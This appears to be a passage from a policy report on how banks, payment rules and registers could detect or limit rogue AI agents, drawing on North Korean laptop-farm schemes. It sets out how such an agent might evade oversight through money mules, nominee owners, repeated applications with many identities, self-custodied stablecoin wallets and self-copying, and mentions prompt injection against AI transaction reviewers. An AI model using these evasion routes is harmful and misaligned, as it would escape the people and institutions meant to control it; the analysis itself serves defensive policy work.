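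These arrangements, which investigators call laptop farms, depend on helpers. One woman in Arizona hosted dozens of laptops for workers at more than 300 American companies, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to more than eight years in prison. The Wangs and their American associates kept at least $696,000, according to the trade publication HR Dive. That is about 14% of the scheme's $5 million, a share that a profitable rogue agent could probably afford to pay.

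In a notice of 13 October 2026, the FBI warned that North Koreans were paying Americans and other Westerners to do a growing range of tasks. Volz lists appearing on camera, taking part in interviews and meetings, verifying false identities, shipping packages, and giving urine samples and fingerprints. Fakti.bg's *FBI*, a Bulgarian news report on the notice, adds that recruiters look for people in financial difficulty and approach them with invented life stories, companies and documents. Some helpers therefore don't know whom they are working for, and people could work for an AI agent without knowing it in the same way.

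Police had no single reliable sign for finding these workers. The FBI worked with the security company CrowdStrike to identify the Texas network behind its September 2026 raids, and CrowdStrike found an average of two new cases a day that month. IC3 lists warning signs for job platforms, including several accounts that share an identity document or internet address, a payment account in a different name, and unnaturally long logins. These signs appear after an account opens or when someone compares it with other accounts. Initial vetting can fail even for sensitive work. The FBI found a North Korean worker at a federal agency in July 2026, and experts quoted in Federal News Network's *FBI investigating North Korean remote IT staffer working for US agency* (2026) said the worker had probably come through a contractor.

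Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that investigators in Texas searched more than 40 homes and took 187 laptops and other devices. According to Volz, the FBI warned the Texas helpers in the sweep instead of arresting any of them, partly to break up the network quickly without waiting for prosecutors. Investigators chasing an AI agent that could copy itself would also have to choose between acting quickly and waiting for prosecutors, with more reason to hurry.

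The comparison with rogue agents has limits. Employers' identity checks are often lighter than banks', and the workers are humans whom a state trained and supervises. Only the schemes that investigators discovered are on record, and nobody has published the number of failed applications, so the pass rate is unknown. The known cases do show that, by paying someone who could appear in person in the United States, people who never could held American jobs for years.

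### Borrowed accounts and nominee owners

A money mule is a person who lets someone else move money through their bank account. In the North Korean worker schemes that IC3 describes, the worker gives the employer a third party's account details, and the third party forwards the salary abroad and keeps part of it as a fee. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found the same practice at cryptocurrency exchanges, where local helpers keep accounts through which North Korea cashes out stolen coins. Mules may believe they have an ordinary job processing payments, and the FBI (2025) refers to "witting and unwitting" Americans in the worker schemes.

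A mule's account passes every identity check because the document is genuine, the face is live and the address is right. Checking the same facts more strictly won't help, so the bank has to notice that the account's behaviour doesn't fit its owner. Criminal law can still reach the mule, even if it can't reach the agent. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* reports that Oleksandr Didenko, who sold stolen American identities to workers in the scheme, received 60 months in prison and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million. Such sentences may make an agent's helpers scarcer and more expensive.

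Companies offer similar cover. A nominee is someone listed as a company's owner or director on another person's behalf. The Wangs set up shell companies (companies with little or no real business) with websites and financial accounts. Prosecutors say another American, whom they did not charge, ran a shell company in the Ohio scheme. A bank that asked for the beneficial owner of such a company might well get the name of a real American with a clean record. If the nominee concealed who was giving the orders, the bank would see a small business with one owner.

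An official register of owners could help investigators find one nominee behind many companies, but the United States has largely abandoned its register. The Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announces a final rule that makes the exemption of American companies permanent, and says FinCEN will delete what US persons had already reported. The rule took effect on 14 August 2026, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that only certain foreign companies registered to do business in a US state must still report, and they do not have to name owners who are US persons. An agent's American nominee could thus own an American company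 without any federal register recording it.

By contrast, European Union member states must keep central registers of beneficial owners, which authorities and banks can consult. The EU's highest court struck down unrestricted public access in 2022 on privacy grounds, and Directive 2024/1640 instead gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering. The registers still depend largely on what companies report, so a company can name a willing nominee as its owner. But they keep the nominee's name on file, which can help authorities and banks notice when the same person is listed as the owner of many companies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public register that would link AI agents to their owners, but it would have the same weakness if those owners were nominees.

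### Five hundred attempts

A human fraudster gets tired or runs out of time, whereas an agent can apply again and again. If each application passes with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose a bank's check stops 99 of every 100 false applications, so that p is 1%. After 500 attempts:

$$P = 1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

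The agent would get about five accounts on average, so a check with a 1% failure rate raises the price of an account but doesn't keep a persistent applicant out. If each attempt costs the agent $10 in documents, computing and phone time, the average account costs $1,000. This is the C_retry term in Qu and colleagues' break-even condition.

The attempts would be independent only if firms assessed each application without comparing it to earlier ones. But firms can check whether the identity document, device, internet address or face has appeared before. If a firm recognises a document it has already rejected, trying it again does not help the agent. The table shows how the agent's chances of passing fall if each group of linked attempts counts as one, again at a 1% pass rate. The groupings are illustrative.

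| How firms link 500 attempts | Attempts that count | Chance of at least one account |
|---|---|---|
| No firm links anything | 500 | 99.3% |
| 50 firms each link their own 10 | 50 | 39.5% |
| All firms share data, and the agent has 10 distinct identities | 10 | 9.6% |
| All firms share data, and the agent has 1 identity | 1 | 1% |

The agent is therefore limited by the number of distinct identities it can get. These are not very hard for criminals to obtain, since the Wangs' scheme used at least 80. With 80 identities and one useful attempt for each, the agent's chance of success would be about 55% even if every firm shared its data. The FBI's October notice describes operators who spread laptops over several homes so that losing one address does not expose the rest. They are trying to keep their attempts independent, which shared data makes harder.

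Linking applications can also expose an account that an agent has already opened. If each later application has a 1% chance of leading the bank to that account, the bank has about a 63% chance of finding it within 100 applications. This risk might lead agents to submit fewer applications to a bank that links them well.

Attempts can also succeed or fail together in a way that favours the agent. Suppose a new type of generated face has a 1% chance of fooling a particular liveness product every time and a 99% chance of never fooling it. The average pass rate is still 1%, so 500 attempts would produce five accounts on average, but the agent would usually get none and occasionally get all 500. If many banks bought the same product, one flaw could let the agent open accounts at all of them. The average pass rate doesn't capture this risk, so it also matters how many firms depend on one supplier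 and how quickly they would notice a sudden run of similar approvals.

### The price of stricter checks

Stricter checks mostly affect honest people. In an invented example, a bank receives a million applications a year, 100 of them from rogue agents. A new check that caught half of the agents but wrongly rejected 1% of honest applicants would turn away about 10,000 honest people, or about 200 for each agent it stopped. Rogue agents would have to be far more common to change this conclusion. A bank would have trouble justifying a check that caught only rogue agents, so most of the benefit would have to come from stopping ordinary fraud.

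In-person checks are hardest on people who live far from a branch, have a disability or cannot take time off work. They also take staff time and would be awkward for banks that have no branches. They add little to the personal data that banks already collect. An AI agent can't visit a branch itself, but it could send a human helper. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that forged papers and local helpers can already undermine the in-person document check that American employers must do on new staff. The agent would still have to find and pay a helper for every account or small group of accounts, and each helper could be questioned later. That would considerably slow an agent that was copying itself, even if it didn't stop the first copy.

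With a digital identity, a government or another trusted issuer gives each person a credential on a card or phone, and the bank verifies the issuer's cryptographic signature. This would remove most forged documents at a low cost per check, although the state has to pay to build the system and replace lost credentials. It could shut out people without a suitable phone, settled immigration status or the original papers. Some designs reduce privacy because the issuer learns of every use and accumulates a record of where each citizen opens accounts, but others let the bank verify a credential without contacting the issuer. Digital identity would not stop mules, who would present their own valid credentials.

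Sharing fraud data is the only one of these options that directly reduces the number of attempts that count. Firms already collect much of the data they would share, so the main expenses are common standards, security and a way to handle disputes. Sharing could seriously harm individuals, because one wrong entry might lead every bank to refuse them. Victims of identity theft would be especially at risk, since false applications use their documents. Face data is the most sensitive to share because people can't replace their faces after a leak. A cautious scheme could begin with document numbers and device records, require human review before any refusal, and delete entries after a fixed period.

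People can also protect their own identities without a shared database of suspects. In 2024, the FBI advised Americans to consider a Self-Lock, a setting in the government's E-Verify system that helps stop others from using their identity to get a job. Banks could support a similar lock on new accounts. It would be a small burden for honest customers, but it would protect only those who knew about it and remembered to use it.

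A bank could combine ordinary online checks with low limits on new accounts, and ask for an in-person visit only when a customer wants to move large sums. An AI agent could still pay for a server through one of these accounts, but it would need many accounts to rent thousands of chips.

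## Testing how well banks spot suspicious payments

Once an AI agent has an account, through a false identity, an account takeover or a human helper, the bank's next chance to notice it is when money moves. Banks monitor transactions for signs of crime and for payments that don't fit the customer. An assessor needs to know whether this monitoring would flag an agent's payments, how quickly, and how much it would burden everyone else.

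### From an alert to a police file

A rogue agent could secretly run a one-person software consultancy whose bank account receives 60 client payments over a month and then pays a cloud company $14,600. The bank's software checks each payment against fixed rules, such as a limit on how much a new customer can send abroad in a week. Many banks also use a statistical model to score how unusual a payment is for that type of customer. A broken rule or a high score creates an alert. The cloud bill alone probably wouldn't trigger one. The software is more likely to react if money leaves the account within hours of arriving, a common pattern in money laundering.

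An analyst then reads the customer's file and recent payments, and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator. The investigator may ask the customer for an explanation or an invoice. A language model can write both, so they are stronger evidence if the bank can check them with someone else, such as the client named on the invoice.

If the suspicion remains, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which many countries call a suspicious transaction report. American banks generally have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. They must file within 30 days of detecting the suspicious activity, or 60 days if they cannot identify a suspect. They must not tell the customer about the report. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) cites benchmarks of about two hours to prepare an average report and up to 21 hours for a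 complex one.

Filing a suspicious activity report does not stop the payment or close the account. Axios' *Why money laundering persists* (2020), written after a leak of such reports, says that banks often filed them long after the criminals had moved on, and seemed happy to keep the customers. An agent could rent a second server and move to it within the 30 days allowed for filing. The bank slows the agent only if it also holds the payment or closes the account.

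None of these steps happens if the software never checks the payment. TD Bank pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that the bank had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions, although its AML programme was adequate on paper. An assessor should therefore first ask what share of a bank's payments its software covers.

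### Names that travel with the money

Under the travel rule, a firm that sends a transfer must pass details of the sender and recipient to the next firm in the chain. In the United States, the rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more and covers the sender's name, address and account number, the amount and date, and whatever the sender gave about the recipient. The receiving bank can then screen the sender against sanctions lists, or notice that several apparently unrelated customers all receive money from one person. Investigators can also see which account to look at next.

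The sending firm can pass on only the details it has on file. If an agent opened its account with a stolen identity, the firm passes on the victim's name. That name still links the agent's payments to each other, which is of some use to investigators. When the money comes from a self-custodied wallet, there is no sending firm to supply these details.

The rule might rarely apply to a freelancing agent. The median job in the Remote Labor Index paid $200, far below the threshold, and the American rule does not cover card payments, which many small firms use to pay for cloud services. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to lower the threshold sharply for cross-border transfers and apply the requirements to cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency firms still have duties for larger transfers, because FinCEN's 2019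 guidance already treats the existing rule as binding on them.

### A thousand innocent accounts for each agent

Rogue agents' accounts would be rare, and this limits what any detector can do. Suppose that rogue agents run one account in every 100,000. A detector flags 90% of the agents' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's. The chance that a flagged account belongs to an agent is:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.00001}{0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.09\%$$

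A bank with 10 million customers would have 100 such accounts. The detector would flag 90 of them, along with about 100,000 innocent ones. If the bank automatically froze every flagged account, it would lock out roughly 1,100 innocent customers for each agent it stopped. For even half of its flags to be correct, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 111,000.

Human review improves these poor numbers. The next table shows the results if analysts clear 99% of the innocent accounts and keep 90% of the agents' accounts flagged.

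| Stage | Agents' accounts | Innocent accounts | Innocent accounts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 100 | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |
| After the detector | 90 | 100,000 | 1,111 |
| After human review | 81 | 1,000 | 12 |

If an analyst could clear an account in ten minutes, reviewing all 100,000 would take about 17,000 hours, or nine people for a year. At two hours each, it would take more than 100 people. The bank could then ask the remaining 1,000 customers to appear in person, which would be far less burdensome than asking everyone. The table is optimistic in assuming that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the analysts'. For example, an account that resembles a small software firm may get past both.

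A bank can also search only the customers who pay for cloud computing. If they make up 1% of its customers and include all the agents, the search covers 100,000 accounts instead of 10 million. With the same error rates, the detector would flag about 11 innocent accounts for each agent it found. The false-alarm rate would probably be higher in this group, since cloud customers resemble agents more than other customers do.

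All of this depends on the guess of one account in 100,000. The true figure may be zero today, in which case every alert would be false.

### What an agent's account might show

Banks have no confirmed accounts run by rogue agents to learn from, so any list of signs is informed guesswork. The signs below follow from what an agent would need to do, and each also appears in lawful accounts.

| Sign | Why an agent might show it | Lawful accounts that share it |
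|---|---|---|
| Activity at all hours | Software does not sleep | Web shops, subscription services, trading software |
| Many small payments in | It earns from gig work or publishing | Freelancers, app developers, online sellers |
| Spending mostly on computing | Servers and model access are its main costs | AI start-ups, small software firms |
| No wages, rent, tax or groceries | Nobody lives on the income | Business accounts whose owners spend from another account |
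| Several accounts with the same payees and timing | Copies of one program run them | Related companies, or firms using the same accounting software |

Round-the-clock activity is the weakest sign because any scheduled payment can produce it. Spending on computing is harder for an agent to avoid if it rents its servers, but thousands of start-ups have the same expense. The absence of human spending could be a stronger sign. A business that makes money for a year without paying its owner or the tax office is unusual, but a bank would have to wait that long to see the pattern.

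Banks could notice similar behaviour across several accounts much sooner, but only if they share information. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act allows American financial firms to do this when they suspect money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 firms have registered to take part, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). About 65,500 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing that year.

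These signs will become less useful as more people let AI agents run lawful businesses, because a bank that looked only for automation would also flag its customers' lawful agents. It would do better to check whether a human is responsible for the account, for example by calling the registered owner and asking what the business does, although a paid helper could still pass that check.

### How police use the reports

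American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. That is about 13,000 a day, more than any agency could investigate. The reports go into a database that 464 law enforcement, regulatory and security agencies can search. Users, including federal agencies with a direct connection, made more than 63.9 million searches that year.

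Figures from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, best show what the database does. In 88.6% of the cases they opened, the main suspect had at least one filing under the Bank Secrecy Act. These filings include reports of large cash transactions as well as suspicious ones. But only 11.7% of the cases began with a filing. The rest started some other way, and the filings then supplied evidence. FinCEN also surveyed people who search the database, and 91% of respondents found it valuable, though the agency cautions that the low response rate limits what the survey can show.

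A rogue agent would probably be discovered in a similar way. An AI developer, a cloud company or a theft victim would raise the alarm, and investigators would then look for anything connected to the agent. Section 314(a) of the same act lets them circulate suspects' names through FinCEN to nearly 14,000 institutions. In fiscal 2025 they made 1,065 such requests, which produced more than 64,000 positive responses. If investigators knew one of the agent's false identities, a request could quickly uncover other accounts in the same name. However, a request requires reasonable suspicion of terrorism or money laundering, which might be lacking if the agent had earned its money honestly.

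Critics object that many reports are never acted on. American Action Forum's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* cites an estimate by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, that law enforcement pursues a median of 4% of reports. Axelsen and colleagues note that firms in Denmark filed more than 80,000 reports in 2023 and that fewer than half received any follow-up. Such counts can miss reports that are ignored at first but used by investigators years later.

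In *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) compared the reports that firms in 28 European countries filed between 2006 and 2014 with money-laundering convictions over the following three years. More reports went with more convictions, though each extra report added less. But both had been rising over time, and when the researchers allowed for that common trend, countries whose reports increased did not have a statistically detectable increase in convictions. The data are old and exclude convictions for other crimes, such as fraud or drug dealing, in which a report may have helped.

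One explanation is that banks report too much. Regulators can fine a bank for failing to report, while a useless report takes only staff time, so banks have a reason to file whenever they are in doubt. Compliance officers told Jensen and colleagues that they call these "defensive reports". The useful reports then get lost among the others. A report about an agent's account would be easy to overlook, because it might describe nothing worse than an odd pattern of small payments.

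Banks also differ in how closely they look for suspicious payments. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) used the American shale gas boom as a natural experiment and found that banks with higher shale growth filed fewer reports. Their results suggest that lax banks end up with criminal customers. An agent that applied to many banks would also end up at lax ones, even without planning to, because its accounts would stay open only at the least attentive banks. Testing an average bank would therefore overstate the protection against such an agent.

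### Money seized and crime deterred

The best-known estimate of how much criminal money the authorities catch comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime report *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011). The report combines earlier studies to estimate that criminals had $1.6 trillion (range $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion) available to launder through the financial system in 2009. It puts the share that authorities seized or froze at "probably around 0.2%", or about $3.2 billion. The uncertainty about the total makes little difference, since the share would be between 0.14% and 0.27% across the range.

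Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, found that AML rules had an even smaller impact on criminal finances, less than 0.1%, and cost more than 100 times what authorities recovered. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his inputs of $3 billion recovered each year out of $3 trillion in criminal income, and compliance costs of more than $300 billion. The amount recovered is almost the same as in the UN estimate, so Pol's lower rate comes mostly from a higher estimate of criminal income and adds little independent evidence. Pol warns that the data are poor and that his findings "cannot be definitive".

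If an agent needed $219 million a year for 10,000 H100-equivalents, seizing 0.2% of that would make no practical difference, because the $438,000 lost would be less than the cost of one day's computing.

Defenders of the rules reply that seizure rates are the wrong measure because they leave out crimes that people did not commit because the money would have been hard to use. They also leave out the fees, delays and mistakes that the rules cause for launderers who succeed. Judge and Kashyap (2024) consider the American system expensive and sometimes a threat to civil liberties, but still think it plays a pivotal role in law enforcement and sanctions.

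The reply is right about what seizure rates measure, but there is little evidence of the benefits they miss. In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive, though they did find that the system helps the authorities prosecute criminal enterprises. Reuter rates the results "somewhere between disappointing and wretched" in Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*. The evidence is thin partly because governments have barely tried to measure the effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that the effectiveness of American efforts against illicit finance is unknown because agencies neither share an overall goal nor collect the necessary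 performance data.

Some obstacles might matter more to an agent than to a drug cartel. The agents in the Remote Labor Index were near break-even, so a money mule's fee or a few weeks without access to an account could make a freelancing agent lose money.

Monitoring works much better when a victim reports the fraud quickly. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program helps victims of online fraud recover money that has gone abroad. In fiscal 2025, victims reported $362.6 million to the program, and its partners froze $182.2 million (50%) and returned $95.5 million. Half of the frozen money came from business email fraud, the crime METR uses in its example of how a rogue agent could get income. An agent that lost half of every theft would have to steal twice as much to cover the same expenses.

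The 50% rate would not apply to all fraud, because the program handled only 392 referrals, averaging $925,000 each, and victims don't report every theft. It applies even less to honest income, because a freelancing agent's clients would have no reason to complain as long as the work was good.

### Fewer rules, more judgement

American regulators are trying to make AML programmes less bureaucratic. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging them by their effectiveness and treating flaws in a programme's design separately from failures to carry it out. Firms would have to direct more attention to high-risk customers than to low-risk ones, and FinCEN accepts that no firm can detect every illicit payment, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. Other bank regulators proposed matching rules, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Under its version,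 supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), which still described these rules as proposals in late October.

This could help the search for rogue agents if banks use the time they save to investigate better. But the new approach would steer analysts away from customers with low risk ratings, who could include an agent posing as a small consultancy. FinCEN could correct this by adding accounts that no human controls to its list of national AML priorities, which the proposals would require banks to consider in their risk assessments.

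Other changes have postponed or loosened compliance duties. At the end of 2025, FinCEN delayed anti-money-laundering requirements for certain investment advisers until 2028 (Bolter, 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs*). *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that a forthcoming rule will set out how far banks must go to identify their customers and the owners behind them.

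Regulators also want banks to use more AI. The law firm Pillsbury says the April proposal supports AI tools by removing disincentives to use them, but Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* lists the effective use of AI among the matters the proposal leaves for later. Both can be right if the proposal would make it less risky for banks to try AI without setting a standard for how well it must work.

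Axelsen and colleagues worked with a Danish cryptocurrency start-up to build a prototype that combines fixed rules with AI agents that investigate alerts and draft reports. They tested it on 816,227 sales of gaming tokens on OpenSea, an online marketplace, which produced more than 3 million alerts. In one case, the AI flagged a new wallet that kept trading back and forth with the same seller for $60 to $65 a time, and suggested that the trades might be fake. The alerts were based on rules rather than confirmed crimes, so the test shows that AI can assemble a case file but gives little idea of how often it would miss a criminal.

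Independent measurements of that error are scarce, and a bank can't easily get one by checking a sample of the alerts its AI closed. In the earlier example, an AI reviewer that replaced the analysts and performed equally well would wrongly close alerts on 9 agents' accounts, along with alerts on about 99,000 innocent ones. A random sample of 1,000 closed alerts would usually include none of the nine, so the bank would find no errors even though the reviewer had missed one agent in ten.

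A bank would learn more by planting test accounts that behave as an agent might and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer caught 90 out of 100, its true detection rate for accounts of that kind would probably be between about 83% and 94%. The test should also include misleading text, because an AI reviewer reads invoices and payment references written by the customer, which could contain instructions meant for it. Axelsen and colleagues concluded from their prototype that fixed checks belong in rules that run before the language model. Instructions in a customer's text could not affect those checks.

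## Setting rules for payments made by AI agents

Banks could look for rogue agents more efficiently if lawful agents identified themselves when they paid. Google, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the card networks have designed ways for an agent to spend money with its owner's permission, and several writers on AI policy want the law to require something similar. Owners benefit from taking part because a signed record protects them if the agent makes a mistake. A rogue agent doesn't have this incentive, so an assessor has to consider how each scheme affects agents that don't take part.

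### A purchase with a signed instruction

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a common set of technical rules for shopping agents, sellers and payment firms. Its main component is the mandate, a record of what the user has told the agent to buy. The user signs the mandate with a cryptographic key, typically one on their phone, so that others can check which key signed it and whether anyone has changed it since.

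Suppose the owner of a small software firm wants to rent an eight-GPU server for a week, which costs $3,360 at the $2.50 per chip-hour used earlier. She doesn't want to sit and wait until one is free. Under the 2025 design, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. She tells her agent what she wants. The agent writes an intent mandate for one server, for one week, at no more than $3,500, valid until Friday. She reads it and signs it.
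2. The agent finds a cloud company with a free server. The company offers it for $3,360 and signs the offer, which commits it to that price.
3. The agent checks the offer against the mandate and accepts it. If the owner were present, she would approve and sign this exact purchase herself.
4. The agent asks the firm that stores her card details to supply a payment credential, so the agent never needs the card number.
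5. The payment reaches the card network and the bank that issued the card, along with a note that an AI agent was involved and that no human was present. The bank approves or declines it.

The bank has checked the owner's identity and can refuse the payment. The owner can set a lower limit or let the mandate expire. If the agent rented a $5,000 server, the signed limit would also help her in a dispute, but it would prevent the purchase only if the seller or a payment firm compared the limit with the price.

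A valid signature proves only that somebody used the owner's key. A rogue agent that had taken over the owner's phone could also sign mandates, and one that had opened a card account with a stolen identity could sign them in the victim's name. AP2 is therefore no stronger than the card issuer's identity check.

Visa and Mastercard launched their own programmes, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, in 2025. In both, the agent pays with a token, a substitute card number that works only for that agent and within limits that the cardholder sets. The bank can cancel the token without cancelling the card. Visa has also published a method for approved agents to sign their requests to online shops, so that the shops can let them in instead of blocking them as bots. A shop can infer much less from a missing signature, because human customers don't sign their requests either.

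### A purchase with no account

Coinbase released x402, which lets a program pay a website directly in stablecoins, in 2025. Its uses, as Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, include agents that pay for digital services. The name comes from 402, a code for "payment required" that web standards reserved decades ago and that few sites ever used. An agent that wanted to put one question to an AI model, at a price of two cents, would buy the answer as follows:

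1. The agent sends its question to the seller's server.
2. The server returns code 402 with the price, the stablecoin and blockchain it accepts, and the address to pay.
3. The agent uses its wallet's private key to sign a transfer of exactly two cents to that address, and sends the question again with the signed transfer attached.
4. The seller checks the transfer, or leaves this to a company called a facilitator, which also puts the transfer on the blockchain.
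5. The server returns the answer.

Nobody in this purchase has to give a name or open an account. Gong contrasts this with conventional finance, where software "cannot simply appear as a counterparty". If a company manages the agent's wallet, it can know the owner's identity and limit spending. An agent that holds its own key is limited only by its balance. A seller can refuse a particular address, but the agent can move its money to a new one.

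| | AP2 purchase with a card | x402 purchase from a self-custodied wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows a human's name | The bank that issued the card, and usually the seller | Possibly nobody |
| Who can cap the spending | The owner, through the mandate, and the bank | Whoever set up the agent, while they still control it |
| Who can cut the agent off | The owner, the bank, the card network and the seller | The seller, the facilitator if there is one, and a stablecoin issuer that can freeze coins |
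| What a rogue agent would need | A stolen key or an account in a false name | A wallet with money in it |

Developers can combine AP2 mandates with x402 payments. A seller could then insist on a signed instruction from an identifiable human before accepting stablecoins, but x402 itself does not require this.

### Denton's case for using payment firms

Peter Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England, set out the general argument for controlling agents through finance on the Bank's staff blog in September 2025. The views are his own, not the Bank's. Denton starts from the controls that governments have considered on the computing power used to train AI models. Those controls are practical because computing power is easy to detect and measure, sellers can withhold it, and few companies supply it. But they do little to limit a model after training, when access to tools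 can make it much more capable.

Money is one of these tools. Denton argues that finance has the same useful properties as computing power, because payments are measurable, a few networks carry most of them, and those networks can exclude a user. He draws on the political scientists Farrell and Newman, who describe how firms at the centre of a global network can observe and block what passes through it. He reasons that if agents depend on Visa, SWIFT or Stripe, withdrawing access would work as a "kill switch" even when an agent runs on many computers in several countries. Governments could also easily relax such controls if fears about AI proved exaggerated.

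He suggests five measures that would restrict agents' finances but not humans'. The right-hand column shows how they would apply to an agent that hides that it is an AI.

| Measure | Effect on an authorised agent | What it would take to affect a rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| Register wallets that agents control | Authorities know whose agent it is | Somebody has to find the unregistered wallet |
| Manage APIs, the connections through which programs use a service | Firms decide what each agent may do | The agent has to use the API and not the website meant for humans |
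| Cap agents' wallets by purpose, number of payments or value | Mistakes cost less | The firm has to know that an agent controls the wallet |
| Flag unusual payments that agents start | A human can review them | The firm has to know that an agent started the payment |
| Prepare powers to deny service in high-risk situations | The agent loses access in an emergency | Investigators have to know which accounts it uses |

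Spending caps do little unless other rules limit how many wallets an agent can control. A cap of $500 a day per wallet would still allow an agent to rent one eight-GPU server, which costs $480 a day. The agent would need 1,250 wallets to rent 10,000 GPUs. That is a small inconvenience if it can create wallets freely, but if every wallet needs a registered owner and each owner can have only a few, the agent has to find hundreds of people or false identities.

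In response to the objection that agents could use cryptocurrency, Denton argues that most economic activity, including hiring and procurement, still involves regulated finance, so an agent would have to convert its coins through firms that authorities can watch. He adds that networks tend to become concentrated whatever their designers intend, which would make exchanges and stablecoin issuers chokepoints too. The argument about conversion does not apply to an agent that both earns and spends stablecoins through x402. But such an agent would still depend on the issuer if it used a major stablecoin, so the argument about concentration is stronger.

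Denton's claim that an AI system without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale" is more plausible for a system seeking 10,000 chips than for one seeking a single server. He also leaves open who would run the controls. He suggests that a central bank could hold the emergency powers, consumer regulators could register wallets, and industry bodies could set API standards, or a new authority could do all three.

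### Know Your Agent and A-corps

Proposals for "Know Your Agent" checks would extend customer checks to the software that acts for the customer. Gong lists five things that a market needs to know once an agent can start a payment:

- who authorised the action
- what instructions limited it
- which counterparty the agent chose
- whether the seller delivered the service
- how somebody could reconstruct the events afterwards

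An AP2 mandate shows what the agent was authorized to do and within what limits, and leaves evidence for a later investigation. An x402 payment on its own records the amount and the two addresses, which may reveal the counterparty but not the human behind the agent. Neither shows whether the seller delivered. The checks also have to cover the services an agent relies on, which may include another company's model, a wallet operator, a data provider and other agents. Gong argues that someone has to establish that each important step stayed within the original instructions.

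*How to Count AIs* proposes a legal structure for such checks called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could own property, make contracts and appear in court, and its owners would have to disclose who they are. An AI manager would hold the A-corp's private key and could issue credentials with narrower powers. For example, one copy of an agent could read the accounts while another could spend up to $100. A public register would list the matching public keys and the limits on each agent's authority, such as a maximum of $10,000 or an end date. A bank or seller could check a credential against the register in a fraction of a second and reject any transaction outside its limits.

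Under this structure, nobody would have to decide which copies of a program count as the same agent, because the law would treat anything done with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act. Owners would normally have limited liability, so they could lose only what they had put in. Someone could therefore put very little money into an A-corp that did risky work, and its victims might recover almost nothing. The scholars who propose A-corps reply that courts can already hold a company's owners liable in some cases, and that legislators could widen that liability if this proved inadequate.

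They also argue that A-corps would give an agent less reason to copy itself out of its owner's control. The copy would have no credentials or share of the company's assets, so it would be "effectively unbanked", and sellers of computing power would prefer customers they could sue. That preference should be strong when a seller gives credit or signs a long contract, but weak for a small x402 purchase, where the seller is paid at about the time of delivery and has little left to sue over.

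*How to Count AIs* accepts that voluntary registration would not be enough. Agents could lie about having credentials, and some sellers want anonymous customers or would rather not ask. People whom an agent harms without ever dealing with it, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, cannot check its credentials beforehand. The proposal would therefore require agents to register before they take economically significant actions, and require businesses to verify them. Businesses that skipped the check could face penalties such as joint liability for the harm the agent caused. A lighter version would apply only to sectors such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

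A rogue agent will not register, so only the duty on businesses could affect it. But a business can refuse an unregistered agent only if it recognises that the customer is an agent. The proposal promises no new identity checks for humans who buy things for themselves, so an agent that passed as human would face the same checks as it does today. A business could therefore verify every agent it noticed and still sell to agents it mistook for humans.

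### American banks and agents that log in as customers

Large American banks ran into this recognition problem in October 2026. Customers had been giving AI assistants their usernames and passwords, and the assistants logged in as if they were the customers. Some banks also detected agents that phoned call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article that relies mostly on unnamed sources.

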